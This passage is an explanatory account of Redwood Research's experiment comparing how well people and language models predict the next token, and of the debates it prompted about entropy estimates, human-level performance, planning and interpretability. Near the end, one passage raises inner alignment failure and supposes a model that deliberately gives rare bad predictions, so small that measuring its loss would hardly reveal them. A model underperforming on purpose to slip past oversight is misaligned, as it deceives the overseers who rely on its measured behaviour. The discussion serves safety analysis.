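Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, objected that Shannon had been trying to measure how well an ideal predictor could do, not how well people do. The experimenters replied that Shannon's subjects had stood in for that predictor, so his result was still a fair estimate for people. This reply is more convincing for the top of Shannon's range, 1.3 bits, than for the bottom, 0.6 bits. Someone could achieve 1.3 bits with the subjects' guesses and a record of how often each guess was right, but Shannon's experiment didn't show that a person could reach 0.6.

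Barnett also pointed to a 1978 study in which Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter. A player who divides their money according to the true probabilities makes it grow as fast as possible, so the final sum can be used to estimate how predictable the text is. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give the result as 1.25 bits per character on the same text Shannon used, while *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives a range of 1.25 to 1.35. Barnett said this higher estimate agreed with Redwood's, and the experimenters added a note to the post saying so. They also pointed out that betting has the same weakness as their game, because badly calibrated players lose money.

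The agreement is less impressive after conversion to tokens. Cover and King's range becomes a perplexity of about 49 to 67, which overlaps the top of Shannon's range. A human perplexity far above 60 would be out of line with both studies. The conversion also magnifies small differences, so an extra 0.1 bits per character raises the perplexity per token by more than a third.

We can't tell from either study whether people beat a small model. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, had a perplexity of 23 to 29 in Roger's memorisation test. That is better than the result for Cover and King's bettors but in the middle of Shannon's range, and the texts were different.

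### Roger's correction

In his 2024 comment that the original results were slightly overstated, Roger singled out the claim about GPT-2 small, writing, "I no longer think GPT-2-small is not clearly worse than humans". Taken literally, this suggests he had come to think GPT-2 small might be clearly worse than people, which would be much more than a slight correction. The wording is almost certainly a slip, and deleting the "not" doesn't fix it, because the original post contains no claim that GPT-2 small was worse than people. He seems to have meant that he no longer thought people were clearly worse than GPT-2 small.

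The paper does not consistently reflect this change. In the discussion, Shlegeris and colleagues still say that people are worse than "even small language models the size of GPT-2-small". The abstract makes a more cautious claim, but one of the two models it mentions, GPT-2-large, is not on the list of models for either game. Roger's comment and the abstract fit the evidence from the second game better than the discussion does, because the errors that make people look worse could be larger than the gap between people and GPT-2 small.

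## What the result was taken to mean, and its place in Redwood's research

The result surprised some of the people with whom Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues discussed it. GPT-2 wrote less coherently than a person, so they had expected it to be worse at predicting the next token too. Shlegeris and his co-authors replied that a model has a limited number of parameters. A model that imitates all human text must use some of them for anything that helps it guess the next token, including habits of phrasing whose absence no reader would notice. A model that only had to write coherently could learn one reasonable way to continue a text and ignore the others, so with the same number of parameters it should write more coherently but predict less accurately.

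### Good predictions and bad prose

Suppose people end a certain kind of review in four ways, each a quarter of the time. A careful writer gives 97% probability to their favourite ending and 1% to each of the others. A model gives 20% to each of the four endings and 20% to one that makes no sense. The writer's reviews are all fine, while one in five of the model's is nonsense. But when both have to predict other people's reviews, the writer's average loss is 5 bits and the model's is 2.3, close to the best possible loss of 2.

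The model's writing looks worse in longer texts. If a text contains ten such choices, the model avoids nonsense in all of them only 11% of the time. Its lead as a predictor also grows, from 2.7 bits to 27, because the losses add up across the choices.

A model also works under different conditions when it predicts and when it writes, as *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains. In training, as in Redwood's games, the predictor sees the real text so far, so a bad guess does no harm to the next one. When a model writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Even if it goes wrong on only 1% of tokens, a 200-token text has more than an 85% chance of containing an error.

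People don't normally write by predicting one token at a time. One commenter on the August 2022 post pointed out that authors develop their understanding as they write, and go back to edit. The commenter thought a novel would probably be garbage if a different author had to add each token.

Shlegeris and colleagues also concluded that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to train a useful model, because much of the task is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which doesn't help with most applications. They thought other tasks would probably teach a model more from the same amount of data. But text for next-token prediction is so cheap that the task is still the best choice for the first and largest stage of training.

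They offered no measurements to support this view. Jacob Cannell, the commenter who argued that the brain predicts better than the player, objected that a learner can't easily tell in advance which details will matter later, so learning to predict all of them may be less wasteful than it looks. He agreed that current models learn inefficiently, and thought people need far less text than models partly because they choose what to read.

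### Barnett and Shah on human-level performance

Matthew Barnett accepted Redwood's measurements but thought that describing models as "wildly superhuman at language modeling" would mislead readers. He said that people build language models to write, so the models should be judged on their writing. He gave the example of a robot that learns tennis by imitating experts. Most people would say it had reached human level when it played as well as a person, even if it had long been better than people at predicting an expert's next muscle movement.

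Barnett proposed a different test, in which judges read long passages and try to tell which ones a model wrote. The model counts as human-level when the judges can no longer tell reliably. One advantage is that a model that passes could take over work from human writers.

The experimenters replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the task that the models are trained on. One of them added that "language modeling" would be an odd name for producing good text, since some language models, such as Google's BERT, can't really generate text. Barnett answered that a language model is, by definition, a probability distribution over whole sequences. Predicting one token at a time is just a convenient way to build one, so he thought it more natural to test models on long texts.

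Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that longer texts wouldn't change the result. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so

log P(t₁, …, t_N) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_N | t₁, …, t_{N−1}).

Each term on the right is a next-token score, so a predictor with a lower average loss per token on a collection of texts also gives those texts a higher total log-probability. Shah agreed that models might still be worse than people at writing novels, but he considered that a separate task from prediction, as different as composing music is from playing it.

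Barnett then asked how likely a text would be under the true distribution of internet articles. An article by a human expert should be fairly likely, because the distribution consists of what people write. A long article by a model of that time would probably contain something incoherent that no person would write, so the article would be extremely unlikely. He took this as strong evidence that people are better than models at whole sequences, even though they are worse at predicting single tokens.

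Barnett switches between two measurements in this argument. He had defined the better language model as the one with the lower cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability a predictor gives to texts that people wrote. But his evidence was about how probable the predictor's own texts are among human texts. The careful writer in the review example does very well on the second measurement and badly on the first.

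Barnett partly recognised the problem, noting that a person's cross-entropy would probably be very high because some kinds of text would never occur to them. But he thought this didn't make people worse than models, since a model also assigns a tiny probability to almost every real article. Shah replied that any long sequence has a tiny probability, as a long series of coin flips does, and that the model's probability for an article could still be far higher than the person's.

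Barnett also suggested narrowing the target, for example to articles by Shah. Shah pointed out that no model could then beat him, because whatever he wrote would be correct by definition. He doubted he could pass Barnett's test if the target were internet text in general, because a judge who learned from experience would notice the peculiarities of his style and the kinds of internet writing he couldn't imitate. He also thought using human judges would favour people, just as using a model as the judge would favour models.

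Shah was right that longer texts don't reverse Redwood's result. Loss measures how well a predictor covers the whole range of human writing, and it can stay low even when the predictor's own writing has serious faults. In the review example, putting a fifth of the probability on nonsense raises the model's loss by only 0.3 bits. Barnett's test would expose that fault quickly, but a model with a narrow range could pass it if each judge read only a few texts. Barnett's complaint about the wording is still reasonable. In the 2024 paper, Shlegeris and colleagues dropped the phrase and called models superhuman only at next-token prediction, the task they're trained on.

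### Knowledge and planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan cite Redwood's experiment among the arguments for next-token prediction. One of their two reservations is that the comparison may be confounded, because language models can store more general knowledge than people can. Shlegeris and colleagues themselves say in the 2024 paper that some predictions on OpenWebText may require more memory than a person has, and Oh and Linzen also attribute the models' lead partly to memory.

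Knowing facts such as which county a town is in is part of predicting a news story well, so models' advantage in such knowledge is consistent with the claim that they predict better, but it weakens the result as evidence that they understand language better. Researchers could separate knowledge from understanding of language by letting players look things up, or by using texts that need little outside knowledge. Redwood did neither, although leaving out word fragments, and with them many rare names, narrowed the gap in the first game.

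The other reservation is that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a puzzle in which several paths lead from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections and has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must look ahead to see which path reaches the goal. After that, each point leads to just one other.

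Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles. On new puzzles of the same kind, the models chose the first step no better than chance, so with five paths they were right about one time in five. When the researchers supplied a first step, even a wrong one, the models usually followed that path perfectly. A model like this predicts most tokens correctly when it can see the true earlier ones, yet it fails about four puzzles in five. Models did much better when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, which requires no planning.

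The puzzle is artificial and doesn't show how often web pages contain tokens that depend on planning. If such tokens are rare, a model could fail on all of them with hardly any effect on its top-1 accuracy or perplexity.

### Whether better predictors are harder to understand

Redwood cared about the result partly because of its work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had suggested that models might become easier to understand as they approached human level, and then harder again as they went beyond it. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019).

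In a reply to Barnett, one of the experimenters wrote that a model that predicted about as well as a person might mostly use clear concepts that people also find useful for prediction. But if even small models predict better than people, they probably contain "alien abstractions" that people can't easily understand, which could be a serious problem for interpretability.

The conclusion depends on what "human level" means in Olah's suggestion. GPT-2 may have predicted text better than people, but it wrote far worse. If "human level" refers to general ability, GPT-2 was still in the range where Olah suggested that better models become easier to understand. Roger's later doubts about GPT-2 small also make it unclear whether that model had passed human level even at prediction.

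A model also doesn't need strange concepts to score better than people. It can do so by knowing more surnames, or by distinguishing a 99% chance from a 90% one. A table showing how often each word follows every other word would contain more exact frequencies than anyone could remember, but anyone could look up an entry and understand it. In the August post, even Redwood's two-layer model counted as better than people, but the game depended so much on calibration that this result is a poor reason to think the toy model was already too advanced for people to understand.

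Redwood soon produced some evidence that a small model can be understood, at least in part. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a paper from later in 2022, its researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". They traced the answer, "Anna", to a group of components that, among other things, detect which name has appeared twice. But people find this task easy too, so we can't learn much from the paper about how models make the predictions that people can't.

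The experiment better supports the practical advice in both the post and the paper, which is that researchers should expect a model's predictions to reflect information about a text that the researchers lack. If a model gives a high probability to a token that looks wrong to a researcher, the researcher may be mistaken.

A commenter on the August post drew a different conclusion from playing the second game. The commenter argued that because models are so much better at the game than people, people can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is trying to predict the next token or has learned some other goal that looks like prediction. AI safety researchers call the second case an inner alignment failure, and the commenter worried that it would be hard to detect outside the training data.

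However, a computer can measure a model's loss on any text whose continuation is known, including text outside the training data, so people don't have to judge the predictions by eye. The commenter's worry applies more to situations that no test covers, and to rare departures from good prediction. Suppose a model deliberately gives a bad prediction once in every 10,000 tokens, adding 10 bits of loss each time. Its average loss would rise by only 0.001 bits per token, and a person reading the predictions would be unlikely to notice the bad ones, because they wouldn't know what the best prediction was.

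### A small project at Redwood

Redwood was founded in 2021 and began with a more ambitious project on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training it on them. The researchers wanted a system that would never continue a story with someone getting injured, but they fell well short. Much of their other work in 2022 was on interpretability. Besides the paper on GPT-2 small, they developed causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of a model by replacing internal values that should not matter if the explanation is right. They also studied how polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things, could result from the way a network divides its limited capacity.

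On 31 March 2023 an anonymous group that included two AI safety researchers published a long critique of Redwood. They listed the prediction experiment as one of six research projects on Redwood's website, but did not assess it separately. Overall, they considered the quantity and quality of the research underwhelming for an organisation that had received about $14 million for its own operations. They also criticised Redwood for having few senior machine learning researchers and for publishing many results only on the Alignment Forum, which few researchers outside the AI safety community read.

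Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that the organisation was producing too little research and said its most important mistake had been growing too quickly. *Interpretability in the Wild* had impressed the critics most, but Thomas said Redwood considered causal scrubbing substantially more important.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, thought the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years, because failures always seem predictable afterwards. The critics had also said that Shlegeris had a limited background in machine learning research. Steinhardt considered him weaker at experiments than most people with a doctorate in the field but very strong conceptually, and some of the critics said this had changed their view of him.

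The prediction experiment has little bearing on whether Redwood spent its money well, because it took three weeks and paying the players in the first game would have cost roughly $5,000, assuming half a minute per guess. It also reached readers beyond the Alignment Forum. A commenter on the August post had suggested a preprint, and the work came out as one before appearing in a journal.

Journal review changed Roger's opinion of both the result and peer review itself. He was glad the reviewers' questions had helped him correct something he had posted online, and he said he had underestimated how useful peer review could be for finding honest mistakes in experimental design. But he was wary of drawing too strong a lesson from one short project.
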